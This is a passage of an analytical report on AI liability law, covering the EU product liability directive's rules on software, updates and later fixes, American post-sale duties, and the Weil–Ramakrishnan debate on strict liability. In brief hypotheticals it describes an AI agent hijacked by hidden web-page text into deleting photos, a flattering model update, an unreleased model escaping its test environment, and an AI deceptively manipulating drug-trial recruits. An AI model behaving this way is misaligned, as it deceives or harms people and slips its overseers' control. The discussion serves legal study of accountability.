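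The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The effect on injured people depends largely on whether the override would cover ordinary negligence and product liability claims, which mostly rest on state law. If it covered only state rules on safety testing and reporting, people hurt by a known flaw could still sue the developer that left it in place.

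## Product liability reform and the duty to keep software safe

Some American lawmakers have proposed immunity for AI developers, but the European Union is making developers easier to sue. New EU rules that start on 9 December 2026 impose strict liability for defective software, including AI systems, and hold companies liable for some flaws they could have corrected after release. This gives developers a stronger reason to fix a flaw, but European judges may consider the fix when they decide whether the earlier version was defective.

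The rules come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985 and instructs member states to change their national laws. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers products released earlier. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products released on that day covered by neither directive. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

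### What the directive covers

Article 4 of the European Union's product liability directive lists software as a product. Under the directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help judges interpret the articles, this applies whether the software runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. OpenAI would struggle to argue in Europe, as it does in San Francisco, that ChatGPT is a service.

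An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company can't exclude its liability in its terms of service, and member states can't cap the amount. According to the recitals, a company also can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A warning therefore protects a developer less in Europe than it would under the RISE Act, the US bill that would reward developers for documenting their models' failures.

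The directive allows claims only by people, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, or the loss of private data. A job applicant rejected by biased software would have no claim under it, and neither would Hugging Face over the July 2026 intrusion, though both might have claims under other laws.

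It is less clear whether the directive covers harmful advice, because the recitals say that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her skin, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's medical answers. The claimant's best reply is that the chatbot's software produces the advice, whereas a newspaper only prints somebody's words, and the recitals say software can cause damage "through its execution". Until a court decides, the directive's effect on cases like those over ChatGPT will be uncertain.

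Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services would probably not qualify.

### Flaws that appear after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, a manufacturer that can supply updates has control.

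OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the change matters. The update made the model too flattering, a flaw it did not have at launch. If the directive had applied, OpenAI could not have defended itself by arguing that the original version was safe.

The rule on missing updates covers a company that fails to update its product as new threats appear. Suppose a developer releases an AI agent in 2027 that resists every known attack. In 2028 researchers publish a way to hijack it with hidden text on a web page. The developer could block the attack but doesn't, and a hijacked agent permanently deletes a family's photographs. The developer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe in 2027. Article 13 also prevents it from reducing what it owes by blaming the hacker.

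Lawyers sometimes call this a duty to update, but the recitals state that the directive does not impose "any obligation to provide updates or upgrades". A company that leaves a flaw alone owes nothing under the directive unless somebody is hurt. Other EU laws, such as the medical device rules, require manufacturers to look after products throughout their lives. If a manufacturer breaks a mandatory safety requirement of this kind that is meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective.

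The directive sets no deadline for an update. A developer could argue that the public is not entitled to expect a fix within hours of a flaw's discovery, and a court might agree. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The test for this defence is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so a developer that ignored a rival's published research on the same flaw would fail it.

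A developer that lets people download its model can publish a corrected version but cannot install it for them. It probably still has enough control to be responsible for failing to publish one. Once it publishes the correction, it is much better protected, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation to someone who negligently failed to install it. Ending support for a product may not give the same protection, because a manufacturer that can supply updates has control under the definition even if it has not promised to supply them.

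Claims generally expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period because the law then treats the product as new. Such a modification could also bring an older product under the directive. For example, a chatbot released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules until its developer substantially modifies it.

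This could have discouraged fixes, as the similar provision for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act may do. But the directive's own definition of a substantial modification, which applies where product safety law sets no other threshold, is less likely to discourage safety improvements. To qualify, a modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. A filter that only blocks dangerous advice should therefore not count as a substantial modification, although a new model that can also control the user's computer might.

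### Evidence and presumptions

Article 9 brings European lawsuits somewhat closer to American discovery. A claimant who has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets. Judges can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. An AI developer, for example, might have to explain millions of test results in a short document.

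According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond the country's existing rules. The firm also warns that in many member states, legal advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not protected from disclosure. American companies that run investigations through lawyers may therefore have to hire outside lawyers in Europe, and even then they would probably have to disclose the underlying test records if asked.

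A court presumes that a product was defective if the company does not disclose evidence after being ordered to, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

The presumption in Article 10(4) is probably the most important for AI. It applies if a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or that it caused the harm, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. Under the recitals, for example, someone bringing a claim about an AI system should not have to explain the system's characteristics. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

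European claimants will rely less on a developer's later fix as evidence than American plaintiffs do, because they can win without identifying what was wrong inside the model.

### A later fix under Article 7

Two clauses of Article 7 deal with what a court may infer from a fix. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, including an update, came out before or after it. Article 7(2)(g) requires courts to consider recalls and other safety interventions, whether by an authority or by the company. The recitals add that such an intervention should not create a presumption of a defect.

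| | Rule 407 | Article 7(3) | Article 7(2)(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fixes? | Any measure that would have made the injury less likely | Better products, updates and upgrades | Recalls and other safety interventions |
| When? | After the injury | Before or after the injury | No limit stated |
| What is the effect? | Nobody can use the fix to prove fault or a defect | The fix alone cannot prove a defect | The court must consider the fix, but need not find a defect |

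Rule 407 bars claimants from using a later fix to prove a defect, while Article 7(3) only bars them from relying on the fix alone. Suppose that in March 2027 a chatbot in Germany tells a diabetic to skip insulin, and in April the developer adds a filter to block such advice. If the filter were the claimant's only evidence of a defect, the claim would fail. But the claimant would nearly always have other evidence, such as the conversation itself, and the court could then use the filter to confirm what that evidence suggests. Article 7(3) therefore seems likely to change the outcome of only the weakest claims.

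In one respect the European clause protects more fixes, because the fix doesn't have to come after the injury. If an old downloaded copy of a model hurts someone after the developer has published a correction, a European court still can't find the old copy defective merely because the corrected version exists.

The two clauses overlap because a single change can be both an update and a safety intervention. Tesla's December 2023 update to Autopilot was also a recall, and many urgent changes to a chatbot would likewise fall under both clauses. A court can apply both by giving the fix some weight and requiring further evidence. But a company may find it safer to release a correction as an ordinary improvement, without mentioning the danger, so that it looks less like a safety intervention. This would be bad for users of old copies, who need to know that the update is urgent.

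The fear that a jury will read too much into a repair matters less in Europe, where professional judges decide most injury claims. Those judges still have to give the fix the right weight, and experiments with American judges suggest that judges can find it hard to disregard damaging information. The recitals also let a court treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If a court applied this to a hosted chatbot whose users all share the same model, evidence of a fix that helped one claimant win could indirectly help thousands more.

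### Late laws and an abandoned directive

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and seven at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished; its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria had only a ministry draft five days before the deadline.

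A directive generally cannot create duties for a private company by itself. If Austria is late in passing a law to implement the directive, a person hurt there by new software would have to rely on the old law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ. Finland will keep its rule that a company is liable even for a defect nobody could have discovered, while Germany will still let companies avoid liability for such defects in most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases, but it is unclear whether the directive permits this. Member states also decide how to calculate compensation. The German industry federation BDI complained that the reform would cause legal uncertainty and invite abusive lawsuits, according to its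 entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register (2026). It asked for a narrow interpretation and stronger protection of trade secrets.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue under national fault rules, which can cover victims and harms that the product directive leaves out. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

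Politicians are still arguing about that decision. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was enough.

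Kokalari's answer is weakest for incidents during testing. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before commercial release. A developer can defend itself under the product directive by proving that it had not yet placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an unreleased model escapes its test environment and injures someone, the victim may have to prove fault under national law, without the help that the abandoned directive would have given.

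### American duties after sale

American law requires less of companies once they have sold a product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller must warn people after the sale only if a reasonable seller would do so. This duty applies when the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk that is serious enough to justify the effort of warning people. The seller must also be able to identify people who are probably unaware of the risk and reach them with a warning they can act on. The developer of a hosted chatbot can easily identify and reach its users, because it can show a message to everyone who logs in.

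The duty to recall is narrower still. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically required the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and then handled it carelessly. A company that begins a voluntary recall therefore takes on a risk it could have avoided by doing nothing. It remains liable for the original defect whether or not it recalls the product.

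These limits may matter less for hosted AI. A carmaker sells a car once, but a chatbot developer supplies its model every time somebody uses it. A person hurt in August could argue that the developer supplied a defective product in August, regardless of what it owed to people who had signed up in March.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

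The bill could make it harder for Californians to use a later fix to prove a defect. *Ault* lets them do this in state court, but a defendant can usually move a case to federal court if the plaintiff makes a claim under federal law. Plaintiffs who used the new right might therefore lose that advantage. The bill would give a developer more reason to add a filter, both because future claims would be more likely to succeed and because the filter would be excluded as evidence in more trials.

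In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their proposal does not appear to have become law by early December.

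Criminal liability could encourage or discourage fixes, depending on the offence. Executives who could go to prison for knowingly leaving a dangerous flaw in place would want to correct it quickly. But if the offence were based on harm their model had caused, they might avoid creating any record of the flaw, including a record of fixing it.

### How the standard of liability changes the reason to fix

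A fix helps people already suing only if it adds to their evidence, and what it adds depends on what they have to prove.

| | Negligence | Strict liability | A duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the injured person prove? | The developer was careless | The product was defective | The developer failed to supply an update it owed |
| What might a later fix suggest? | A careful developer would have acted sooner | The earlier version was unsafe | The update was possible, and came late |
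| What if the developer leaves the flaw? | The next victim can call it careless | It pays for later injuries, careful or not | The failure continues, and is itself the wrong |

When a fix is used as evidence of negligence, the developer may have a good answer: nobody could reasonably have known about the flaw earlier. That answer is irrelevant under strict liability, but the fix may still suggest that the earlier version was defective. For that reason, Justice Clark wanted to keep evidence of Harvester's switch to an iron gear box from the jury in *Ault*. Replacing negligence with strict liability therefore does not by itself remove the legal risk of fixing a flaw.

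It can help indirectly, by making victims more likely to win without the fix. If a victim already has a 95 per cent chance of winning, evidence of a fix can add at most five percentage points. Suppose everyone who is hurt sues, and each has a chance *q* of winning without evidence of a fix. In the worst case, the fix makes every past claim a certain win. With *m* people already hurt and *n* injuries still to prevent, a fix that costs nothing still pays if nq > m(1 − q), which is the same as

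q > m / (m + n)

In the first section's hypothetical case of a flaw found early, with 10 people hurt and 50 injuries to prevent, *q* has to be above 17 per cent. In the case of a flaw found late, with 200 people hurt and five injuries to prevent, *q* has to be above about 98 per cent. Strict liability with generous presumptions could plausibly reach the first figure, but hardly any legal system reaches the second. A developer who finds a flaw late may therefore still need a rule like Rule 407, or a penalty for leaving the flaw unfixed.

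Strict liability has a clearer effect on testing, because developers cannot avoid it by staying ignorant. In the earlier hypothetical, a chatbot might tell users to stop taking their medicine, and the developer could test for the flaw for $1 million and fix it for $3 million. Under negligence, the developer saved money by skipping the test. If everyone hurt had an even chance of winning $2 million whether or not the developer had tested, then testing and fixing any flaw it found would cost $1.5 million on average, compared with $2 million for not testing, so the developer would run the test.

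If the average award were below about $1.4 million, skipping the test would be cheaper again. European courts usually award much less for injuries than American juries do, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so strict liability may encourage less testing in Europe than these figures suggest.

A duty to update differs because it concerns what the developer does once it knows, or should know, about the flaw. People hurt before the update was due cannot use the update to show that the developer broke this duty, so a prompt fix carries little legal risk. A late fix is riskier because it confirms that an update was possible all along, and the developer may be tempted to deny that the change had anything to do with safety. But waiting longer increases the number of people who can complain about the delay.

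The EU directive combines strict liability with part of a duty to update. A developer is liable for a defect even if it acted promptly, and it cannot avoid liability by showing that the flaw appeared after release. Its best protection is to fix the flaw so that fewer users are injured.

### Negligence or strict liability for frontier AI?

Legal scholars disagree about which liability standard should govern the most powerful models. Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American courts hold people who do these things liable for the harm they cause, even if they were careful.

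He objects to negligence mainly because courts ask narrow questions when they apply it. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. A court would probably also ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands. Negligence gives a developer a reason to adopt known safeguards. Strict liability also gives it a reason to invent a safeguard or delay the release when a flaw has no established fix.

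In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence takes better account than strict liability of benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth $100 million to society but earns its developer only $20 million, and it causes $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society's net gain is $70 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million and withdraw the chatbot. Under negligence, the developer would not have to pay for the harm and could keep the chatbot running.

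Weil responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, customers should be willing to pay a price that covers the liability. This works if customers receive most of the benefit and can afford the price. Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument when the product is a free chatbot or when the benefits reach people who never use it. But if a model harms mostly people who don't use it, Weil's argument is stronger, because without liability those people would subsidize its users.

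Ramakrishnan also wants courts to change negligence law. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He would also let people sue over some economic and emotional harm caused by such conduct. If an AI agent emptied a customer's bank account, for instance, the customer would not have to identify the developer's mistake. Such a plaintiff would have less need for evidence that the developer later fixed the flaw, so the developer would risk less by fixing it.

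Society relies on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and from disclosing what they find. This worries Ramakrishnan most, and the interviews with data breach lawyers support him. No change to liability rules would solve this problem, so he calls for regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

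### Insolvency and rare catastrophes

Weil writes that once a disaster costs more than a company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. A smaller company that past claims have already made insolvent likewise has no financial reason to fix a flaw, even under strict liability, because its owners lose nothing more if it hurts more people. Compulsory insurance would help, but Weil concedes that regulators would first need reliable estimates of the most harm a system could do. The EU directive lets member states compensate the victims of insolvent companies from separate funds, but this does nothing to make companies fix their flaws.

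For catastrophes that no company or insurer could pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The harm is small enough for a court to compensate, but it shows that the system deceives people to reach its goals. Weil would make the responsible company pay for both the injuries and the larger catastrophe it had risked.

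The size of the award would depend on how often near misses happen. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and 1,000 near misses occur for each catastrophe, an award of $1 billion per near miss would cover the risk. If only ten occur, each award would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that if near misses are this rare, punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the worst outcomes. Courts would also have to estimate how much harm a catastrophe would have caused.

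Such awards would give a developer a strong reason to prevent near misses before release. They are less certain to encourage the developer to fix a flaw that has already caused one. If every victim could win the same large award, the fix would put more money at risk in past claims but also save more in future ones, so the balance between the two would stay the same.

The awards would also make reporting a near miss much more expensive. If a report made a $1 billion award ten percentage points more likely, it would cost the developer $100 million on average, far more than California's fine for not reporting. Courts could reduce this problem by lowering the award against a developer that had itself reported the near miss and quickly corrected the flaw.

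Weil concedes that liability has other limits. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and courts where people were hurt might be unable to collect damages. Liability would not fund safety research that benefits every developer, and governments that build AI respond less to damages than companies do. If warning shots proved rare, he would consider requiring developers to get official approval before release, as drug companies must. Ramakrishnan thinks oversight before release is already urgent.
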